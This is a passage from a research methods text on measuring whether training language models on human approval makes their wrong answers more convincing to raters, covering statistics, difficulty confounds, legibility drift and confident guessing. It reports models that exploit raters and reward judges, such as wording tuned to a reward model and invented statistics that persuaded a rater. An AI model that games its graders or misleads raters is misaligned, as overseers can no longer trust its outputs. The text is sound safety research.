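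In a blind study with mixed arms, a difference in c between the arms has to come from the answers, because raters don't know which arm they are judging and so can't apply a looser standard to one of them. For example, one arm may write more confidently whether it is right or wrong. The main estimate includes this effect, as it should if the approval reward caused it.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. Testing this assumption requires more than one pair of rates, which confidence ratings provide because each possible cut-off for approval gives another pair.

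### How to count "unsure"

Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as rejection, which may have made their correctness arm look safer than it was on the reading task. To see how much such a rule can change the result, suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers from each arm on the same five-point scale.

| Confidence that the answer is correct | Approval arm | Correctness arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 |
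| 25% | 15 | 12 |
| 50% ("unsure") | 15 | 38 |
| 75% | 35 | 27 |
| 100% | 25 | 15 |

The false positive rates are the familiar 60 and 42 per cent if "unsure" counts as rejection. Other rules give very different gaps.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Approval arm | Correctness arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as rejection | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Half count as approval | 67.5% | 61% | 6.5 points |
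| Left out | 71% | 68% | 3 points |
| Counts as approval | 75% | 80% | −5 points |

Raters rejected more of the approval arm's errors than the correctness arm's, 25 against 20. The 18-point gap exists only because the correctness arm's arguments left raters undecided. Berger and colleagues used a version of the second rule for one dataset on detecting faked videos, randomly assigning answers at the midpoint of the scale to one side or the other.

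The right rule depends on what people would do with an answer they are unsure about. Someone who acts only on answers they trust would discard it, which fits the first rule. A busy user who accepts any answer without an obvious fault fits the last rule. If the false positive rate is low only because raters often chose "unsure", the arm failed to convince them, but they did not necessarily see its mistakes.

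The experimenter should report how many verdicts fell at each confidence level, separately for right and wrong answers and for each model, so that readers can apply their own rule. The experimenter must still fix the main rule before anyone sees the results, because the choice of rule can erase the gap. As a safeguard in the experiment on leaky tests, Zhang used software that could not calculate the total number of truly wrong programs until Zhang had signed the analysis specification.

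It also helps to ask raters two questions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both a graded score and a yes-or-no decision from every reader on every case, and analysed them separately. In an approval study, raters could first say whether they would accept the answer, with no middle option, and then say how confident they are. The accept-or-reject decisions give the two rates directly, and the confidence ratings show how much of the gap comes from near-guesses.

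### How many wrong answers the raters must see

The main estimate depends only on wrong answers, so these determine the sample size. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

wrong answers per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the desired chance of detection.

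Distinguishing a rate of 45 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes about 170 wrong answers per arm. Distinguishing 50 from 60 takes about 385, and 55 from 60 about 1,530. To produce 170 wrong answers, a model that is right half the time must answer about 340 questions, and one that is right 65 per cent of the time about 490. If raters judge 170 wrong and 170 correct answers from each of three models, they must give 1,020 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that takes 170 hours of programmers' time, more than the 150 hours Wen and colleagues spent on their whole study.

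With 80 wrong answers per arm, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. Wen and colleagues reported rises of roughly that size for their approval arms.

A small study can mislead even when its result is significant. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and each arm has 80 wrong answers. The result will be significant only if the observed gap is larger than about 15 points, which has about a one-in-four chance of happening. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gap by at least half. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that many human evaluations of language systems are too small. In its survey of one conference, the most common design had three raters, and most experiments used 100 items or fewer. Given the variance typical of most of the paper's datasets, three raters and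 100 items can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Verdicts that are not independent

The formula treats every verdict as a separate piece of information. In practice, verdicts by the same rater resemble each other, as do verdicts on the same question. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction from survey research, which multiplies the sample size by the design effect

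1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the number of verdicts per rater and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater. Suppose each arm has its own ten raters, who judge 17 wrong answers each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 2.6, and the 170 wrong answers per arm become 442.

Giving every rater an equal mix of arms avoids most of this problem. A generous rater then raises both arms' false positive rates, and the generosity cancels in the difference. The remaining variation comes from some raters falling for the approval arm's errors more than others do. Card and colleagues include this variation separately in their simulations and warn that treating all raters as identical may overestimate a study's power.

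More questions can't fully make up for having few raters. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses data from five radiologists to plan a comparison of two ways of viewing heart scans. The comparison would need 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Treating the readers as fixed considerably reduces the number of cases needed, but the conclusion then applies only to those readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general.

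Questions also cluster, because reading tests often ask several about one passage, and a confusing passage can raise the false positive rate on all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ignoring this clustering can make results look far too precise. On DROP, a reading test, the correct standard error of a model's score was three times the one that ignored clustering, while on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger. The size of the problem depends on how similar the questions about a passage are.

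Using the same questions in both arms reduces the variance of the difference, because a hard-to-judge question affects both arms and its effect partly cancels. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of their difference by a third. The full benefit applies only to questions that both arms answered incorrectly.

A mixed-effects model can handle these overlaps together. It predicts the chance of approval from the arm and adds a random adjustment for each source of clustering, such as the question, its passage and the rater. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes a version for three or more models, with adjustments for questions and groups of questions. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses one with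 adjustments for the rated dialogue and the rater. An approval study needs adjustments for questions and raters, and for how each rater responds to each arm. Because a verdict is yes or no, the model should be logistic, meaning it predicts the odds of approval.

Leaving a term out of the statistical model can inflate the standard error. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions, adjusting for subject but not for individual questions gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130. On weakly clustered yes-or-no data, the software sometimes estimates the variation between clusters as zero without warning, and so ignores the clustering.

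Mandujano Reyes also found that only three of five apparently significant differences survived a correction for making 15 comparisons. An approval study with three models has three possible comparisons on each of two rates, or six in total. Naming the main estimate in advance as the single primary test avoids most of the multiple-comparisons problem.

*GYROval* reports that the usual clustered standard errors are too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20 clusters a test at the nominal 5 per cent level gives false alarms 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Most rating studies have fewer than 50 raters. A simple alternative is to calculate the gap between the arms for each rater and test whether the average gap differs from zero. Wen and colleagues did something similar with each rater's overall error rate, which also counts wrongly rejected answers and so tests exploitation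 less directly than the false positive rate would.

### Adding the training runs

The margin of error has to include the variation between training runs as well as between verdicts, because more verdicts can't make up for too few runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds the two variances when comparing separately trained models. *Graph-model gains, edge dependence, and the value of correct claim structure* (2026) does the same with a method that radiologists use when several readers judge the same cases.

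The example has an 18-point gap, with 170 wrong answers per arm and independent verdicts. The margin of error from rating alone is about 10 points either way. If the arms' true false positive rates also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin with one run per arm is about 17 points, so the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 35. Spreading each arm's 170 verdicts over three runs cuts the margin to 13 points without taking more of the raters' time. The true margin would be wider, since the experimenter would have to estimate the variation from only a few runs.

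These quantities are hard to guess, so a small pilot is worth running. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying every factor in the pilot and measuring how much of the variance each one causes. In its applications, one or two factors usually dominated, most often the choice of judge. Card and colleagues suggest then using the pilot's estimates to simulate the whole study thousands of times, running the planned test on each simulated dataset, and calculating how often it detects the gap. The experimenter can simulate adding raters, questions or training runs to see which increases the detection rate most for the money. The pilot's raters should not take part in the main study if their verdicts helped shape the proxy.

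## When the correctness arm becomes more capable

The main estimate compares the two arms' wrong answers, but training on correctness changes which answers are wrong. This change alone can raise the correctness arm's rater false positive rate, as in the earlier example of the 25 hard questions. A more capable model may also make subtler mistakes on the same question. Both effects usually shrink the gap between the arms and so hide exploitation, but they sometimes create a gap where there is no exploitation.

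### How solving easy questions raises the rate

Suppose the starting model fails 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Raters approve 30 per cent of its wrong answers on the easy questions and 60 per cent on the hard ones. The correctness arm learns to solve 50 of the easy questions, and raters approve its remaining errors at the same rates as the starting model's. The approval arm learns to solve none of the 100 questions, but raters now approve 45 per cent of its wrong answers on the easy questions and 75 per cent on the hard ones.

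| Wrong answers that raters approve | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18 of 60 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Correctness arm | 3 of 10 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Approval arm | 27 of 60 (45%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |

The correctness arm's rate has risen by 12 points, although none of its errors is more convincing than before. The approval arm's errors are 15 points more convincing at each level of difficulty, but the raw difference between the arms' rates is only 3 points. An experimenter who saw only the last column would conclude that most of the approval arm's rise also happens under a correctness reward. The study would probably not detect even the 3-point gap, since that takes about 4,300 wrong answers per arm.

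The plain difference splits exactly into two parts:

difference = sum of a × (approval arm's rate − correctness arm's rate) + sum of (a − c) × correctness arm's rate

Both sums run over the difficulty levels. Here a is the share of the approval arm's wrong answers that fall at a given level, and c is the same share for the correctness arm. The first sum measures how much more convincing the approval arm's errors are, and comes to 15 points. The second measures the change in the mix of questions answered wrongly, and comes to (0.6 − 0.2) × 30 + (0.4 − 0.8) × 60 = −12 points.

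### Comparing the arms on questions they all get wrong

The simplest remedy is to count only the questions that every arm fails, as Wen and colleagues did for their starting model and approval arm.

matched difference = average, over the shared questions, of (approval of the approval arm's answer − approval of the correctness arm's answer)

In the example, the shared questions are the 10 easy and 40 hard ones that the correctness arm still fails. If the 10 easy questions are typical, raters approve 69 per cent of the approval arm's answers to these 50 questions and 54 per cent of the correctness arm's, which gives the correct difference of 15 points. The method needs no measure of difficulty because it compares the two arms on the same questions.

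Comparing only the questions that both arms get wrong discards a lot of data. If the approval arm gets half its questions right and the correctness arm gets 80 per cent right, both arms fail on at most a fifth of the questions. Collecting 170 shared failures would then take at least 850 questions. If there is an answer key, the extra questions add little work, because raters only need to look at the shared failures.

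A bigger problem is that the questions every arm still fails are a narrow set, which includes the hardest questions, the ambiguous ones and those where the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 questions in 1,000 and both arms give the true answer to all 20. If the arms share 100 failures, a fifth of those are actually correct answers, and a true gap of 15 points shrinks to about 12. The hand check of the labels is therefore most important for these questions.

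The result also doesn't cover questions that the correctness arm has learned to solve. If approval training had made errors more convincing only on easy questions, raising the share that convince raters from 30 to 55 per cent, the matched difference would be 5 points, but the rise over all 100 of the approval arm's errors would be 15 points.

Sampling several answers to each question recovers some of the lost questions. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of getting a question wrong on a single attempt has about an 81 per cent chance of getting it wrong at least once in 16 attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, drew 64 answers per problem from each of 15 language models. They compared how well checkers caught the models' errors using the problems that every model got wrong at least once. The disadvantage is that this compares a strong model's rare errors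 with a weak model's usual answers.

### Weighting by difficulty

Another remedy keeps all the wrong answers but gives both arms the same mix of difficulty:

standardised rate = sum of (weight of the level × false positive rate at that level)

Weighted by the starting model's mix of 0.6 easy and 0.4 hard, the correctness arm's rate is 42 per cent and the approval arm's is 57 per cent, again a difference of 15 points.

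This works if the errors that remain at each difficulty level resemble the ones the correctness arm no longer makes. They may not, because the 10 easy questions it still fails are probably the trickiest of the 60. Using more levels reduces the problem. The training under study must also not affect the measure of difficulty, which could be the starting model's success rate on each question. Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by their average success rate across all 15 models.

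The choice of weights matters whenever the gap differs between difficulty levels. When only errors on easy questions became more convincing, the gap is 15 points with the starting model's mix and 5 points with the correctness arm's mix. The 15-point gap describes the errors that users of the approval arm would see, and the 5-point gap describes the questions that both arms fail. The experimenter should therefore fix the weights in advance, like the rule for "unsure" verdicts.

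Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The correctness arm's rate on easy questions comes from only 10 answers but carries 60 per cent of the weight. As a result, the margin of error on its standardised rate is about 18 points either way, compared with about 13 under its own mix. The experimenter can fix this by running the correctness arm on many more easy questions until it has produced enough wrong answers to rate.

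Errors on hard questions may not be harder to spot. When Zhou and colleagues had language models check answers without an answer key, the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. But the checkers rejected far more correct answers when the problems were hard. Gupta and Joshi, citing this work, put the rate at 49.0 per cent for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to checkers solving the problem themselves, getting it wrong, and rejecting the correct answer because it disagreed with theirs.

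If human raters behave in the same way, changes in the mix of questions will affect the true positive rate more than the false positive rate. A correctness arm that learns to solve hard questions adds correct answers that raters tend to reject. This lowers its true positive rate, so raters seem worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on its answers than on the starting model's. Applying the same difficulty weights to both rates guards against this, and a pilot on the starting model's answers will show whether either rate depends on difficulty.

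### Questions that only one arm fails

The correctness arm learned to solve the 50 easy questions, so it has no wrong answers to rate on them. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, argue that such an outcome is not missing data, because there is no hidden value to recover. Statisticians call the problem truncation by death, after medical trials in which patients may die before their quality of life is measured.

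*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an invented trial in which comparing the survivors gets the direction of a drug's effect wrong. The drug keeps 60 per cent of patients alive, compared with 40 per cent without it. Survivors' average quality of life is 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug seems to make life worse. But the average with the drug includes many very sick patients whom the drug kept alive, and they score 600. Patients who would survive either way score 900 with the drug and 700 without it.

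*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes principal stratification, the solution Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002. The method sorts patients into groups by what would happen to them under each treatment, and compares the treatments only within a group. Since treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to, the comparison measures a causal effect. In an approval study, the method sorts questions into four groups.

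| | Correctness arm wrong | Correctness arm right |
|---|---|---|
| Approval arm wrong | Raters can compare two wrong answers | Only the approval arm has an error to rate |
| Approval arm right | Only the correctness arm has an error to rate | No errors to rate |

In a trial, each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody can see which group the patient is in. Here, both arms can answer the same question, and checking both answers with the verifier shows which group the question is in. The matched difference is the effect for the first group, so it is a causal effect of the reward on questions that both arms fail.

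*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, a paper on clinical trials, objects that principal stratification describes an unknown part of the population, which may be small or non-existent, and depends on assumptions no experiment can test. The first part of this objection is much weaker when the groups are visible, but the shared group may still be small. Its membership also depends on how good the control is. A correctness arm trained for twice as long would fail fewer questions, so two studies with controls of different strength would measure the effect on different questions.

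### Bounds when the groups are hidden

Published studies often report only each arm's accuracy and overall false positive rate, and the raters may have judged the arms on different questions. Readers then can't calculate the matched difference, but they can work out the range it must lie in.

The method comes from labour economics. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied the Job Corps, an American training programme the government had tested in a randomised experiment. Only employed people have a wage, and the programme changed who was employed. Lee therefore estimated how many people in the larger group had a wage only because of the programme, then removed that many of the group's highest or lowest wages.

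In the example, the approval arm fails 100 questions and the correctness arm fails 50. Suppose the approval arm also fails every question that the correctness arm fails, an assumption called monotonicity. Then half of the approval arm's errors are on shared questions, meaning those both arms fail. Raters approved 57 of its 100 errors, and anywhere from 7 to 50 of those could be on shared questions, so its approval rate on shared questions is between 14 and 100 per cent. Subtracting the correctness arm's rate of 54 per cent gives a difference between −40 and +46 percentage points.

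That range is too wide to be useful, but splitting the data by difficulty narrows it a lot. Both arms fail the same 40 hard questions, so the difference there is exactly 15 points. The difference is uncertain only for the 10 shared easy questions, where it could be anywhere from −30 to +70. Weighting the easy questions by 0.2 and the hard ones by 0.8 gives a range of +6 to +26, which excludes zero. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the range shrinks as the known characteristics predict the outcome better, and closes to a single number if they predict it perfectly.

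The lower limit rises if we also assume that the approval arm's errors on shared questions are at least as convincing as its errors on questions that only it fails. This may be reasonable, since the shared questions are harder. *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"* (Imai, 2008) gives simple formulas for the limits under this assumption, called stochastic dominance. If monotonicity also holds, the true effect is at least as large as the plain difference.

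| Assumptions | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | −40 | +46 |
| Monotonicity, with the data split by difficulty | +6 | +26 |
| Monotonicity and stochastic dominance | +3 | +46 |
| Both assumptions, with the data split by difficulty | +15 | +26 |

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for language models, because training that fixes some answers usually breaks others. Semenova found that it fails even in the Job Corps data, and showed that it need only hold within groups of similar people and that its direction can differ between groups. Similarly, the correctness arm can be better than the approval arm on easy questions and worse on hard ones, as long as the direction is consistent within each difficulty level.

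Zhang and Rubin's method doesn't require monotonicity, but Lee points out that it gives no information unless the two groups' shares of observed outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent. If the approval arm fails 50 per cent of questions and the correctness arm fails 35 per cent, the shares add up to only 85 per cent, so there may be no question that both arms fail.

False assumptions can also produce a narrow range in the wrong place. In Rubin's trial the true effect is +200, but the range under both assumptions is −50 to 0, because neither assumption holds. If researchers publish which questions each arm failed, readers can count the questions that only the correctness arm failed and usually don't need bounds.

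### Subtler errors on the same question

Comparing models on the same questions doesn't remove the effect of ability on their errors. When two models fail the same question, one may contradict itself while the other gives a careful argument that overlooks a single case.

The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues. They had 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and check one another's answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) was 32 per cent on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83 per cent on answers from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. These figures cover only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply on harder problems.

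Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, while weaker models more often contradicted themselves. A language model that searched the answers for such surface errors found fewer in those of stronger models. The drop in self-contradiction that Wen and colleagues saw in their approval arm could therefore come from either exploitation of raters or greater ability.

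The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 is probably larger than an approval study would see. An 8-billion-parameter model and a much stronger one from another company differ far more than two copies of the same model trained differently. The checker and the stronger model also come from the same family, and Zhou and colleagues mention other work in which checking worked best across families. However, the same decline appeared with nearly every checker and in all three subjects.

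The same effect also appeared within one model family. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked as wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, partly because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

A better checker offers only limited help. GPT-4o's advantage over a seven-billion-parameter checker shrank as the models being checked became stronger. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checkers on very difficult mathematics, found that weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct. Even GPT-5 accepted about 21 per cent of the wrong steps.

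Evidence from within a single training run is harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on medical questions with a weak language model as its judge. As the policy changed, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But the policy was learning from the judge's approval, so the rise may reflect exploitation as much as ability. None of the models that Zhou and colleagues compared had trained against the checkers, so their result is better evidence that ability alone can have this effect. For verifiers that use an answer key, Gupta and Joshi still treat a shift in errors during training as a hypothesis.

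There is less evidence about people than about machine checkers. OpenAI has remarked that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it improves, but this describes its raters' experience rather than a controlled comparison. *Plausibility as Failure* concludes that whether a reader catches an error depends on the reader's habits and expectations as well as on the model, so the results for machine checkers may not carry over to people. The closest thing to a direct test with human raters is the correctness arm in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the raters' false positive rate rose only modestly.

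### When ability hides exploitation and when it invents it

| What happens in training | Effect on the gap between the arms | Mistaken verdict | Does matching questions fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correctness arm solves questions where errors are easy to spot | Shrinks | Hides exploitation | Yes |
| The correctness arm solves questions where errors are convincing | Widens | Invents exploitation | Yes |
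| The correctness arm's errors on the same questions become subtler | Shrinks | Hides exploitation | No |
| The approval arm gains more ability than the correctness arm, and its errors become subtler | Widens | Invents exploitation | No |

In the second row, the correctness arm solves 30 of the 40 hard questions and none of the easy ones. Raters then approve 24 of its 70 remaining errors, or 34 per cent. An approval arm identical to the starting model would still have a rate of 42 per cent, so the plain difference would show 8 points of exploitation where there is none. This could happen in programming, where a program that fails one unusual test may look right to a rater and need only a small change to be correct. Correctness training may fix such programs first.

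When the correctness arm's errors become subtler, the right amount to subtract depends on whether the approval arm has also become more capable. Suppose that greater ability makes the correctness arm's errors 10 points more convincing than the starting model's at each level of difficulty, raising its rates to 40 and 70 per cent. The approval arm's rates are still 45 and 75 per cent, so the matched difference falls from 15 points to 5. If the approval arm gained as much ability as the correctness arm, 5 points is the right estimate of exploitation, because greater ability accounts for the other 10. If the approval arm is no better at the task than the starting model, ability doesn't explain those 10 points, and subtracting them hides most of the exploitation.

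The experimenter should therefore report two matched figures, one against the correctness arm and one against the starting model. When only the correctness arm has become more capable, the true effect probably lies between them, here between 5 and 15 points. The figure against the starting model may be too high because it includes effects that any further training would have on a model's answers. Correctness training can also make answers harder to read, which affects the same rate even though it is a change in style, not ability.

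Rating some earlier checkpoints of the correctness arm on the shared questions can narrow this range. Suppose the arm's rate on those questions rises by 0.6 points for every point of accuracy it gains. If an approval arm has gained 5 points of accuracy, about 3 points of the rise in its rate would then be due to ability. This assumes that ability makes errors subtler at the same pace under both rewards. Each extra checkpoint also adds to the raters' work.

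Subtler errors in the correctness arm would have narrowed the gap that Wen and colleagues found in programming, so they can't explain it. But a study that finds no gap is weaker evidence that the approval reward is harmless if its correctness arm has become much more accurate than its approval arm.

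## When the two arms come to write differently

A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, but raters also read the explanation and often judge by it. The correctness arm's writing can therefore drift in ways that change the raters' verdicts, even if its ability stays the same and neither arm exploits the raters.

### Why the explanation drifts

In the ideal case the drift would be small. Every right answer to a prompt earns 1, whether it is clear or garbled, so training makes each of them more likely by the same factor. A style can become more common only if answers in that style are right more often than average. Suppose half of the starting model's answers to a prompt are long and half are short, and that 60 per cent of the long ones and 50 per cent of the short ones are right. Even with the strongest training, the share of long answers can't rise above about 55 per cent. The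 trained policy would give the starting model's right answers, which people could read.

The policy moves further than this in real training, which updates it many times on its own latest outputs, so a small habit that goes with right answers can grow from one step to the next. Only the KL penalty in the objective holds the wording in place, and a weak penalty lets it change a lot. An approval reward steers the wording more than a correctness reward does, because most raters and reward models give lower scores to explanations that are hard to follow.

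### Solutions that people could not follow

The main case is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, using PPO and a program that checked only the final answer. Accuracy became high. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. At around 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the length limit.

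Kirchner and colleagues then gave human contractors 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false without a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model and from the correctness-trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, with a balance of right and wrong ones from each. The campaign also covered models trained for checkability, and 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements in total. The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were less accurate and slower on the correctness-trained model's solutions, and the loss was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve.

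Those questions, where legibility fell most, supply most of a model's wrong answers, which an approval study uses to measure its rater false positive rate. But the experiment doesn't give that rate. Its main measure is accuracy over right and wrong solutions together, which falls whether people approve more wrong solutions or reject more right ones. The short time limit probably also made the effect larger than it would be for raters with ten minutes, since a contractor who needs a minute to read a solution has to guess. Kirchner and colleagues say they could have stopped training at a less accurate but more legible checkpoint, but know of no principled way to choose one.

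### The false positive rate can move either way

On the reading task in the study by Wen and colleagues, drift favoured the control, because many raters answered "unsure" to the control's unconvincing arguments, which counted as rejection. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors could not answer "unsure" and had to make their best guess when time ran out.

How raters respond to text they can't follow can therefore decide the result. In this invented example, raters approve 70 per cent of a correctness arm's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Then a third of its right answers and a third of its wrong ones become unreadable. The approval arm's false positive rate stays at 60 per cent.

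| What raters do with an unreadable answer | True positive rate | False positive rate | Gap between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unreadable answers | 70% | 40% | 20 points |
| Reject it | 47% | 27% | 33 points |
| Guess at random | 63% | 43% | 17 points |
| Approve it | 80% | 60% | 0 points |

The same drift in writing can make exploitation look much worse than it is or hide it completely. One warning sign is a drop in d′, which measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.78 when all answers are readable and between 0.5 and 0.6 in each of the other rows. Subtler errors would lower d′ too, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers.

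The raters' better-calibrated verdicts on the correctness arm's programs suggest that drift isn't inevitable. The whole program has to run, so the reward constrains more of the text.

### Milder losses in later studies

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the written reasoning was clear, they removed the answer from it and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. If the two replies agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient on its own.

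Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Reasoning that was clear before training tended to stay clear, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the scores at the start and end. Sufficiency reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a task that involved rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

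Yu and colleagues trace this to tasks that the model can solve without writing anything out. When they cut the reasoning short at various points, the model's answer hardly changed on 18 of the tasks by the end of training. They also trained copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning was neither used nor sufficient, these copies did about as well as the model that reasoned first, with an average difference of about five points. The explanation in such cases is a by-product, so a rater who checks it for mistakes may find a flaw when the answer is right or none when the answer is wrong.

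*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a smaller loss of legibility. Correctness-only training gave the least legible reasoning of the methods compared, with the average score falling from about 93 to 91, but the rater was a language model. This result is hard to compare with the contractors' because researchers define legibility inconsistently, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Some measure how well a weak checker can catch bad answers, and others measure whether a reader can follow the text. Only the first kind of measure bears on the rater false positive rate, because a text can be easy to follow and still skip the step that contains the mistake.

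Yu and colleagues also found ways to prevent the loss. On eight tasks where sufficiency had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Sufficiency ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. This suits an approval study because the fine-tuning happens before the arms separate, so both can share it.

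Their other method, adding sufficiency to the reward, is riskier for a control. It kept accuracy steady, but it also gives the extra reward to wrong answers with clear derivations. At the weight that worked best, such an answer gets as much reward as a right answer with a vague derivation. An experimenter who uses this method should give the bonus only to right answers.

### Confident guesses

Wording can also change because a yes-or-no reward makes it pointless to decline a question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common alternative, which pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, then

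expected reward for answering = q − λ × (1 − q)

and answering beats declining when q is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With λ at 0, which is the ordinary correctness reward, any chance of being right is worth taking. With λ at 1, the value used in *TruthRL* (2025), the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Even that doesn't discourage guessing on a question with two options, where a blind guess breaks even. Setting λ to 3 would require 75 per cent confidence.

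Guessing can raise the rater false positive rate without making any error more convincing. Suppose a starting model gives 100 unsuccessful answers, 20 of which are refusals. Raters approve none of the refusals and 40 per cent of the other 80, so the rate is 32 per cent. If training replaces the refusals with guesses that are as convincing as the model's other errors, the rate rises to 40 per cent. The approval arm may also learn to guess, since raters seldom reward "I don't know", and the effect then cancels out when the two arms are compared. The simplest precaution is to require an answer from every model, as Wen and colleagues' reading task did. Otherwise the experimenter should count refusals separately.

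Correctness training may also make the guesses sound more certain, but this is less clear. The reward doesn't directly favour confidence, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is hedged or confident. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during correctness training, and that the model was overconfident even when wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained on correctness alone was right 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed complete certainty about every answer.

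Tu and colleagues found mixed results. A 14-billion-parameter model declined 1,136 factual questions. After supervised training on reasoning examples it declined 102, and a similar model trained with reinforcement learning declined 103. Both trained models were worse calibrated than the original. In DeepSeek's much larger model, reinforcement learning improved calibration, reducing the calibration error from 0.496 to 0.317. Correctness rewards therefore don't always cause overconfidence, and supervised training can cause it too. All these studies measure confidence as a number, but raters respond to wording, so a pilot should check whether the answers sound more certain.

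Giving the model an incentive to decline can stall training. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are refusals, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of such failures, which other researchers had already seen in practice and called an "abstention trap". *Beyond Binary Rewards* instead adds a reward term that scores the model's stated confidence, which gave better calibration than training on correctness alone. When that term was the only reward, however, the model learned to give empty answers with a confidence of 0.

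### Putting every answer into one style

One remedy is to have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before raters see it. The closest test of this used an automatic judge instead of people. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics, using rewards from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. Gupta and Joshi cite the 43 per cent figure from this experiment.

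On problems from the following year's competition, the judge gave the starting model's solutions an average score of 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell by 0.169 to 0.472, which removed 43 per cent of the gain. In a separate test on existing solutions, with a larger version of the judge, rephrasing usually moved the score by less than 0.1. The fall therefore probably came from losing wording that training had tuned to the judge, rather than from rephrasing itself.

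The other 57 per cent is not evidence of real improvement. The trained model's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4 per cent, so almost all the solutions were wrong both before and after rephrasing. Rephrasing can remove exploitation that depends on wording but leave exploitation that depends on content. Any faithful rewrite would keep the invented statistics that persuaded a rater in Wen and colleagues' open-access example.

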